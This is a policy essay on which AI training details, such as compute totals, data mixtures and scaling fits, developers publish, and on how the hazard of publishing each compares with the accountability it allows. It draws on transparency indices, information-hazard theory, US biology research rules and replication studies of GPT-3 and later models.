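# Sorting AI training details by the hazard of publishing them and the accountability they allow

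## What training details are and how many are published

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To train one, a developer runs a very large body of text through the program on many specialised chips, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the predictions improve. Training details are the facts about this process, including how much text the developer used and of what kinds, how many chips, which settings, and what further training followed. Developers of the strongest models published many of these details in 2020 but publish few now, citing competition and safety. Critics respond that outsiders cannot check a model when they know so little about how it was made.

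Training details differ in how useful they are to a competitor, though people on both sides of the debate over publishing them tend to treat them as one thing. A competitor could do far more with a complete list of training settings than with a total count of chips. Details can be sorted by what they help someone else build and what they help someone else check.

### One training run, from data to release

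*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes OpenAI's model GPT-3 in enough detail that a reader can follow most of the training run.

The team first downloaded text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 2016 to 2019. A filter kept pages that resembled collections the team already trusted, which cut the text from 45 terabytes, compressed, to 570 gigabytes. A second step removed near-duplicate documents. The team then added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a set of pages it had gathered by following links. Software splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model reads and writes in tokens, and developers count data in them. The filtered Common Crawl came to about 410 billion tokens and Wikipedia to 3 billion, but the team did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training examples,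 yet the model saw less than half of the Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. These shares, the filtering and any ordering of the text make up the data mixture.

A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, in 96 layers. Some newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the number of active parameters (the ones a given token uses) matters as well as the total. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training starts. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between corrections. GPT-3's batch size was 3.2 million tokens.

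The next stage is pre-training. The model predicts each next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters according to the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens this way, with roughly 100,000 adjustments.

Developers measure the total arithmetic done in training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The GPT-3 team put the version with about 3 billion parameters at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, a petaflop/s-day being 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second kept up for a day. That is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a day, or about 4.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> for the run. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024, which is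 about 140 times as much. Training on this scale needs a cluster, a large group of chips joined by a fast network. OpenAI used part of a Microsoft cluster of V100 chips and divided the model among them because the larger versions would not otherwise have fitted in memory.

Large runs are too expensive to repeat. The GPT-3 team discovered that a bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, but it could not afford to train the model again. So developers experiment on small models first. They may then fit an equation to the results to predict how a larger run will turn out, which is called a scaling fit.

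Pre-training produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes post-training GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training strengthens whatever earned a better judgement. GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this step. Wan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as since drawing developers' attention away from text collected from the internet.

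Finally, the developer chooses how to release the model. It can publish the weights (another name for the parameters), so that anyone with the hardware can run the model, or it can keep them and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to the model and get text back. Publishing the weights reveals the model's size and layout, even if the developer doesn't write them down, but it doesn't reveal the data or the course of the training. API access was the most common form of release among the models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and most developers did not publish their training code.

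### Aggregate figures and recipes

An aggregate figure is a single total that describes a training run, such as its compute, tokens, parameters, chips or energy. A recipe is the set of choices that make a run succeed: the data mixture, architecture, hyperparameters, reinforcement learning method and scaling fits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, tracks training compute, parameters, dataset size, cost and hardware for more than 3,200 systems, and nearly all of these details are aggregates.

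The table sorts examples from GPT-3, GPT-4 and the AI21 Labs model. The AI21 figures come from Wan and colleagues.

| Detail | Group | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Aggregate | 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP (AI21 Labs) |
| Training tokens | Aggregate | 300 billion (GPT-3) |
| Parameters | Aggregate | 175 billion (GPT-3) |
| Energy | Aggregate | 570,000 to 760,000 kWh (AI21 Labs) |
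| Data mixture | Recipe | Five sources with their shares, and the filtering steps (GPT-3) |
| Architecture | Recipe | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide (GPT-3) |
| Hyperparameters | Recipe | Learning rate 0.6 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, batch of 3.2 million tokens (GPT-3) |
| Reinforcement learning method | Recipe | The name of the method and little else (GPT-4) |
| Scaling fit | Recipe | The form of the equation, without its constants (GPT-4) |

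Finding a recipe costs money. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The final pre-training run, which most aggregate figures describe, took only a fifth of the money, though these are one company's estimates for a small model.

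Some facts about training fall in neither group, such as how much a developer pays the people who write its training examples, whether it tells customers that it trains on their conversations, and company-wide totals. For example, OpenAI has disclosed the electric power capacity of all its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia processor). That figure does not show how much of that capacity any one training run used.

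The border between the two groups is blurred, and the scaling fit is the best example. Let C be the compute of a run and L its final loss. OpenAI fitted the equation

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

to small models that it had trained by the same method as GPT-4. Here c is the loss that no amount of compute removes, b is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest shrinks, and a sets the scale. The small models used a thousand to ten thousand times less compute, and OpenAI reports that the equation predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. So the whole fit is three numbers, fewer than the five shares in GPT-3's data mixture. Yet a developer who holds them for a method that works can tell what a run ten times larger will gain before paying for it. Without them it would have to run the experiments itself. By length a scaling fit looks like an aggregate, and by use it is a recipe.

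OpenAI did not publish a, b or c, but it did publish a chart of the fit, with the compute axis rescaled so that GPT-4 sits at 1. If K is GPT-4's compute and x = C/K, then L = (aK<sup>b</sup>)x<sup>b</sup> + c. The rescaling does not change b or c, so a reader could in principle estimate both from the chart. Publishing K, which is an aggregate figure, would put real units on the axis. How much an outsider could do with the result is a separate question, because the fit holds for OpenAI's unpublished training method and was measured on OpenAI's own code.

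Aggregates can also reveal part of a recipe. Parameter and token counts are both totals, but a developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide how to split it between a bigger model and more text, and anyone who knows both totals can see that decision. The GPT-3 team, for example, wrote that it had trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual.

### Disclosure from GPT-3 to 2026

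The GPT-3 paper covers both groups. It also discloses the bug and the leaked benchmark questions, and analyzes which results the leak might have inflated. That passage would help someone check GPT-3's scores but not build the model. The learning rate would help a builder, but an auditor would probably have little use for it.

Three years later OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, which has long sections on capabilities and safety. On training, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", OpenAI withheld the architecture and model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Because one sentence covers the whole list, a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI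 thought the parameter count dangerous, commercially sensitive, or just not worth separating from the rest. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A later review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), judges that public transparency has declined in some respects as the products have grown more sophisticated.

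Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most systematic record of what companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people build other products on. In the third edition (December 2025), Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4%, and the companies could then contest the results. A company could also earn a point by stating that it lacked a figure and naming the supplier that held it.

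The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The drop of 18 points overstates the change, because the team rewrote most of the test between the two editions. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered for the first time with low scores, and without them the 2025 average is about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

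Changes in the scoring rules don't explain all of the decline, because some companies did disclose less. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores the second time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. AI21 Labs disclosed its compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

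On compute, companies earned 26% of the available points on average. Nine of the 13 named their compute provider, which is easy to disclose. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run used. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no compute points. Wan and colleagues note that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the models that probably used the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least. They suggest that companies see compute as a competitive advantage and that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. They also argue that IBM's full marks on the 34 resource indicators show that a company can still choose to disclose. IBM's example is fair evidence about commercial pressure but weaker evidence about safety, because its $10 million model, with 8 billion parameters, is far from the frontier and a leading laboratory would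 learn little from the recipe.

No newer edition seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, judging by Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report that treats the 2025 scores as current. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides newer evidence and avoids the problem of the changing test by applying the same 24 pre-training indicators from the 2025 edition to 41 releases, old and new, from 17 model families. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed level 7 times. DeepSeek fell from 6 to 3. Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but Meta never again published a breakdown by named source like the one it gave for the first Llama. The sample contains only models with public weights, so it provides no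 direct evidence about GPT or Claude. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both authors then checked the scores, though the second check was not independent of the first.

Developers' transparency scores also depend on the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The average was 64% of the maximum, against 37% in Islam and Zaman's sample. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. Developers disclose less about the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some releases do include it, mostly from research groups, and Islam and Zaman count 14 whose makers described the data well enough for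 others to reproduce it.

Developers do not consistently publish aggregates and withhold recipes. Among the 27 releases in Islam and Zaman's sample that offer weights but little else, 23 included the size of the training data, an aggregate, and 10 included the methods for processing it, which are part of the recipe. But only two of all 41 releases met the criterion for the compute of the final run, which is also an aggregate. Some of the others included partial figures, such as hours of chip time, but without enough explanation to meet the criterion.

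## How to judge the hazard of publishing a detail

Publishing a training detail is hazardous if it helps someone do harm that they otherwise could not do, or could do only later or with more money or effort. Judging the hazard requires several separate questions about both the detail and the people who might use it. The questions below come from philosophy, biology policy and security research, and most of that work was about other technologies.

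### Kinds of information hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper first sorts these hazards by the form in which the information spreads.

A data hazard comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In AI training, an example is a complete configuration, with the exact learning rates, data shares and filtering code, that another developer could load and run. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. A well-prepared weapons developer who learns that a fission reaction can power a bomb can work out the rest, and sometimes just seeing that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it. One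 training example is the idea that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to reason at length before responding. A competent laboratory that knows this approach works can search for the settings itself.

An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public. Researchers publish far more proposed improvements than any laboratory could test at full scale, so a developer that names the two it used in its largest model saves others a long search, even if both papers have been online for years. A template hazard comes from examples that others can copy, such as the way a rival firm organises its work. IBM's breakdown of its Granite budget is a mild case, since another company could adopt the proportions without seeing IBM's data.

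A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about whoever makes it. If a developer announces a training run ten times larger than its last, rivals learn roughly how many chips it has and how hard it intends to compete. They may spend more in response, although the number does not help them train anything. Bostrom's remaining form, the evocation hazard, comes from vivid wording that stirs up harmful states of mind, which training details rarely contain. In general, recipes create data and idea hazards, while a compute or chip total mostly creates a signalling hazard.

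Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who threatens us. A competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival, who may intend no harm, and the loss of intellectual property is a special case of it. OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for withholding GPT-4's training details. If a published learning rate helps another company catch up, OpenAI may lose customers, but the public may well gain from the extra competition, unless the rival is careless or the catching up makes everyone rush. Bostrom set out only to catalogue harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of information, so the fact that a detail fits one of his categories doesn't show that anyone should act on the hazard.

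Secrecy can also give information away, because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A technical report that described everything except the reinforcement learning method would therefore suggest that the method was valuable. OpenAI's blanket refusal in the GPT-4 report avoids this problem, but it hides harmless details as well as hazardous ones. A developer could avoid the problem and still publish harmless details by deciding in advance, for all its models, which categories of detail to withhold, so that an omission would reflect company policy and reveal nothing about the particular model.

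### Dual-use research rules in biology

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to do harm. The US government has had policies on such research in the life sciences since 2012. The most detailed was the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which combined three earlier ones.

Research fell into the policy's main category if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin. Experts had to expect one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or escape standard tests. They did not have to be confident, only to think the outcome had more than a trivial chance, and they could ignore outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Finally, reviewers had to judge that the results could be "misapplied to do harm with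 no, or only minor, modification" and so pose a significant threat. A stricter category covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

The scientist first flagged the work. A review body of at least five people, set up by the university or company, then weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. Anyone with a direct financial interest in the project had to step aside. The plan covered how the scientists would conduct the research and communicate it, and the funding agency had to approve the plan before the sensitive experiments could start. Placing a project in one of these categories did not necessarily mean that it should go unpublished.

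The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners assessed it, write that the government quickly rescinded it after introducing it. Executive Order 14292, issued in May 2025, suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The order also led to the current rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on 20 July 2026.

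The new policy covers research with any biological agent, rather than a fixed list, if the research could lead to one of seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society. Those consequences can include an information hazard, so Bostrom's term is now part of US policy. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. If research might meet it, a single national body, independent of the scientists, must review it before an agency can fund it. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, kept the projects it had already flagged on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance, according to its 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue that guidance. Infectious disease experts have objected that the restrictions could leave the country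 less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

American rules on dangerous biology, sometimes cited as a precedent for withholding knowledge, mostly restrict experiments. They exempt purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The government suggests that journals consider a stricter review than usual and tells research institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, writes in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The prohibitions also work through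 federal funding, whereas the companies that train the strongest AI models mostly spend private money. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded biology research would take a new law.

The biology rules therefore support having people who do not profit from the answer review each kind of detail. They offer much less support for letting an AI developer decide alone whether a detail is dangerous, since the developer gains commercially from keeping it secret.

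The change from a list to a judgement about risk is also relevant to training details. Scientists can check a list quickly, but a list misses whatever its writers did not foresee. A list of sensitive training methods would probably become outdated faster than a list of pathogens, because developers often replace their methods. General questions about risk stay useful longer, although two reviewers may answer them differently.

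### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, write that publishing AI research can help people misuse the technology but can also help others protect against misuse. They argue that the balance between these effects differs between fields and depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the knowledge anyway.

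With software flaws, both factors can favour publishing. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Criminals may also have found the flaw already, in which case keeping it secret doesn't protect users from them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the debate within AI borrowed its concepts and conclusions from this example, and that publishing AI research may not favour defence in the same way. If someone publishes a method that makes a model better at writing fraudulent messages, a patch can't protect the people who receive them. Banks and email providers can build filters, but those take time and catch only some of the messages.

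The argument works best when attackers and defenders want different things from the same publication. Many training details don't fit this pattern. A better learning-rate schedule improves both a fraudster's model and a bank's fraud detector, and who benefits more then depends on who has the chips to use it and who acts first. Other details, such as the GPT-3 paper's account of benchmark questions that leaked into the model's training data, mainly help people who check models.

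A laboratory that keeps a method secret usually cannot tell how many competitors have discovered it independently, because they also keep it secret. It may continue withholding a method that every serious rival already knows, while only auditors and academics, who have no laboratory of their own, are left without it.

### Properties that change the hazard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) describes how AI companies can protect their techniques from theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This definition covers most of a training recipe, including scaling fits and ways of cleaning data, but excludes raw datasets, compute and model weights. The report lists six properties that affect how easily an insight leaks or how much it is worth, based on a workshop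 with 20 experts and a literature review.

Three of the properties describe how hard a secret is to keep. Size is the amount of information in it, from a tuning trick that fits in a few sentences to a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need it to do their jobs. Medium is where it is kept, such as code, design documents or researchers' heads. The same recipe is often in all three, and a thief needs to get it from only one.

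The other three properties matter more for publication. Observability is how far outsiders can infer the insight from the system's behaviour or other visible signs. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can see that it reasons before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback transfers easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who obtained the technique before its inventors published it would have gained no finished model, but could have improved every language model they later trained. A learning rate tuned for one model of one size transfers much less well. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon others find it.

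Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should share, so using their properties to sort details for publication goes beyond their work. Size, access and medium no longer matter once a developer has published a detail, but they help to estimate whether it would have leaked anyway. If a detail fits in two sentences and several hundred engineers use it every day, it will probably leak, so withholding it gains the developer little time. A compact insight can still be important. The experts at the workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

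It is possible to put a rough number on shelf life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. Suppose that a detail cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor s. Average progress in the field would deliver the same saving in about

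t = 8 × log<sub>2</sub>(s) months.

A trick that halves the compute then gives a head start of about eight months, and one that saves a quarter of it (s = 1.33) gives about three months. This estimate applies only to details whose benefit is saving compute, and the rate is an average over a period that ended in 2023. Part of that average comes from ideas that laboratories published. If they publish less, a developer who depends on public research may progress more slowly, and a leaked or published trick would then give it a longer head start.

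### Five questions in order

A reviewer can draw five questions from these sources to ask about each detail. The answers to the first four show how hazardous the detail would be to publish, and the fifth question helps when those answers are uncertain.

| Question | Answers that lower the hazard | Answers that raise it | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use the detail? | Only organisations with large clusters and no wish to do harm | Small teams, or well-funded groups that intend harm | Bostrom on enemies and competitors; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on resources |
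| What would it save them? | A few hours, or a mistake they would soon notice | Months of experiments or a large share of the compute | The "minor modification" condition in the U.S. Government's 2024 policy |
| Could they learn it anyway? | The model's behaviour shows it, or many groups are close to finding it | It leaves no trace and few people know it | Shevlane and Dafoe on independent discovery; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on observability |
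| For how long does it matter? | Something better will replace it within weeks | It will improve several generations of models | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on shelf life |
| Can the developer undo publication? | A partial or delayed version comes first | The full detail comes out at once | Bostrom on failed suppression |

The reviewer should first ask who could use a detail. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe helps only those with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. They add that a thief without those resources could sell it to someone who has them. Nobody needs to buy a published detail, so the reviewer should consider the most capable reader as well as the typical one.

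The reviewer next estimates replication uplift, which is the time, money or compute that the detail would save a reader beyond what they could already find out. How much past disclosures have saved other developers is a separate matter of evidence, but a reviewer can often tell a large saving from a trivial one by checking what the developer spent to find the detail. The reviewer then lowers the estimate if readers could learn the detail anyway, and uses its shelf life to set a date after which the hazard is small.

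Publication is close to irreversible, because a developer can release a withheld detail later but cannot make readers forget a published one. Trying to suppress it may even draw more attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Irreversibility is a reason to wait when the answers to the other questions are uncertain. It cannot justify secrecy by itself, because it applies equally to every detail, including the harmless ones. Waiting can also hinder accountability, since an auditor may need the information while the model is in use.

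Developers often have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Under the 2024 biology policy, reviewers could recommend research on enhanced pandemic pathogens only if no equally effective, less risky method could answer the same question. Developers can apply the same rule to a disclosure by checking whether a range would serve readers as well as an exact number, or a description as well as working code.

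Suppose a developer has found a data filter that halves the compute needed to pre-train a model to a given standard. Only organisations that can pay for a large training run could use it, which excludes most criminals but includes rival companies and some governments. Besides halving their compute, it would save them the experiments that led to the filter. They could not easily infer it from the model's answers, although several of them are probably testing filters of their own. By the formula above, the developer's advantage would last about eight months, or somewhat longer if rivals publish little. Publishing the filter therefore carries a real hazard, most of it commercial, and the developer could remove much of that hazard by waiting a year or two. For the leaked benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data, a reviewer could stop after the second question, because knowing about the leak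 saves a builder very little.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

A protocol for making a pathogen more contagious enables one kind of harm, and scientists can describe it in advance, which is why the US rules can list seven or nine outcomes. Most training methods have no such outcome. A more efficient optimiser or a better data mixture raises a model's general ability, so it improves the model's medical advice, code and help with fraud. The condition that results could do harm with little or no modification also fits these methods badly, because someone who reads about a better optimiser still has to collect data, pay for a training run, and then use the finished model to do harm.

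Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also distinguish narrow insights from broad ones. They write that techniques for medical reasoning have very different implications from techniques that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. For insights that improve AI in general, they say it is highly contested whether wide sharing or control is better for society, and they expect that the answer may change as AI systems develop. On this evidence, a developer cannot justify withholding a general pre-training method by citing biology alone. It would need a further argument, for example that faster progress in every field is itself dangerous.

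The comparison is stronger for post-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), scaffolding (software around a model that helps it plan and use tools) and prompting techniques are relatively cheap and simple, so small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen public models without the resources for full training. Many developers publish their weights, having already paid for that training. Anyone with a few rented chips and some skill could then use a detail about post-training, and a reviewer could no longer assume that the cost of a large cluster keeps dangerous users away.

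This is a serious argument, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what could happen and do not measure how much small teams have gained in this way. The low cost of the methods also weakens the case for secrecy, since a small team that can apply a cheap method can often try many variants and find a good one without help. Researchers have already published many post-training methods, so one more may add little. But the experiments are cheap only if the team can tell which variant worked. That is easy for a skill with an automatic test, such as writing code that runs, and hard for a skill that needs laboratory work to check.

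The training details that most resemble a pathogen protocol are therefore those that serve a narrow purpose and cost little to use. An example would be a set of training examples and a scoring method that teach a public model to help build a biological weapon. A reader could use them for one known harm with little modification or expense, so a developer would have good reason to withhold them even if they took only a few days to create. A method that saves millions of dollars in general pre-training may carry less risk of misuse, because far fewer people can use it and most of them want an ordinary commercial model. A reviewer can learn little about the hazard of a post-training detail from the reader's budget. The judgement depends mainly on which skill the method teaches and whether published methods already teach it.

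## Which disclosures have sped up replication

Few people have directly measured how much a published training detail helped another developer. The most complete record covers attempts to reproduce GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022. Since then, researchers have compared hundreds of models statistically, measured how long open models take to match closed ones, and traced published methods into other people's code.

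### Reproducing GPT-3

In 2022 an analyst compared nine models similar to GPT-3 and estimated how much each kind of disclosure helped, or would have helped, their makers. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters but not its training code or its dataset. The estimates are one person's best guesses, and most have wide ranges.

| Disclosure | Replicator | Estimated saving | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
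| Hyperparameters (published) | Anyone reproducing GPT-3 | 8% of the compute | 1% to 20% |
| Hyperparameters (published) | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code (withheld) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Dataset and processing code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The estimated 8% saving from knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters rests on two guesses about how much of the total compute goes to choosing hyperparameters for a large model. A researcher at an industry laboratory thought it was perhaps 10%, and the analyst guessed 35%. The analyst gave the researcher's figure three times the weight, which produced 16%, then halved the result because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar published models. On a replication costing about $6 million, the saving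 is roughly $440,000.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, based the hyperparameters of its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on GPT-3's because it could not afford to run its own search.

Training code would have helped EleutherAI about four times as much as it would have helped Meta, which was building a GPT-3 replica called OPT-175B, because the two teams started with different resources. EleutherAI's volunteers worked on their training software from December 2020 until they released their model in February 2022. Meta had experienced engineers and its own code, and its training logbook covers about 11 weeks. The leading developers needed outside code even less. The analyst was 90% confident that publishing such code a year or more late would speed up any of them by a month at most.

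Some of the difference between EleutherAI and Meta arises because most of EleutherAI's contributors worked far less than full time. Two months is a seventh of the time EleutherAI took, and two weeks is nearly a fifth of the period in Meta's logbook, so Meta's gain may not be smaller than EleutherAI's as a share of the work. It is smaller in calendar time, which matters if developers are racing.

The missing dataset was a smaller obstacle for EleutherAI than the missing code, because collecting and cleaning text is easier than writing efficient, bug-free training software. EleutherAI built a public dataset called the Pile without funding, and Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B. This may have saved Meta, the stronger team, a week or more, though the analyst was unsure.

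These estimates all concern a model whose general design was already public, so they provide little evidence about a method that nobody outside one laboratory has thought of.

### Compute and know-how across 809 models

A much larger comparison asks how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from knowing how to use it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's compute as C = 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted the equation

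ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better or worse than their compute predicts, which the researchers call its "secret sauce". The remainder belongs to the individual model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it to a compute multiplier. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so its models score as if they had used about 60 times the compute of models from small developers. By the same equation, a published trick that halved the compute a model needs would raise a score of 50% to about 56%.

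Compute explains most of the performance of frontier models. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period of the data, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80% to 90%. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between those two models, while shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Know-how matters much more below the frontier. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% used 50 times less compute by the end of the period, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the drop. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than the small developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences in score across all models, and up to 34% in narrower samples of large developers' models.

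The frontier result is less secure than the figure of 80% to 90% suggests. Mertens and colleagues had no published compute for the large proprietary models and relied on estimates from a single website, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's later Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is an eighth of that, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point, because GPT-4 came out four months earlier and Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is 26 times as large. From GPT-4 to a model the size of Grok 4, compute grew only about 24-fold, which still exceeds the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, but by a far narrower margin. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and found that scale remained the main driver, but this removed the large proprietary models from the comparison.

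The data also stop in March 2025. They exclude ten reasoning models because the researchers could not measure the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress appears to depend somewhat less on scale. The tests cover only general knowledge and, as a check, mathematics. Many of the 809 models are versions of the same few base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 independent training runs.

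The developer effect also reflects things other than secrets, including high-quality data, engineering, and teacher models, which are larger models whose output a developer uses to train a smaller one. The formula for C leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, so a company with a good teacher looks more efficient than it was. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are too imprecise to distinguish from those for small developers, although these are companies whose methods rivals would most like to know. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for the developer and the release date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Even a company that knows all its own methods gets uneven results, so an outsider with one published recipe should not expect to match its best model.

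With those reservations, the regression suggests that a recipe can help a developer reach modest performance with far less compute, but cannot replace the compute needed for top performance. The evidence is indirect, because Mertens and colleagues compared finished models and did not observe what happened when a company published training details.

Some methods also reverse the pattern. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites work suggesting that much algorithmic progress steepens the scaling curve, so it saves more compute on larger runs. Publishing such a method would help a developer with a large cluster more than one with a small cluster.

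### How long open models take to catch up

Developers with less compute fall behind the frontier, as expected if compute decides who reaches it, but not by much. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was four months behind the leading closed models. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

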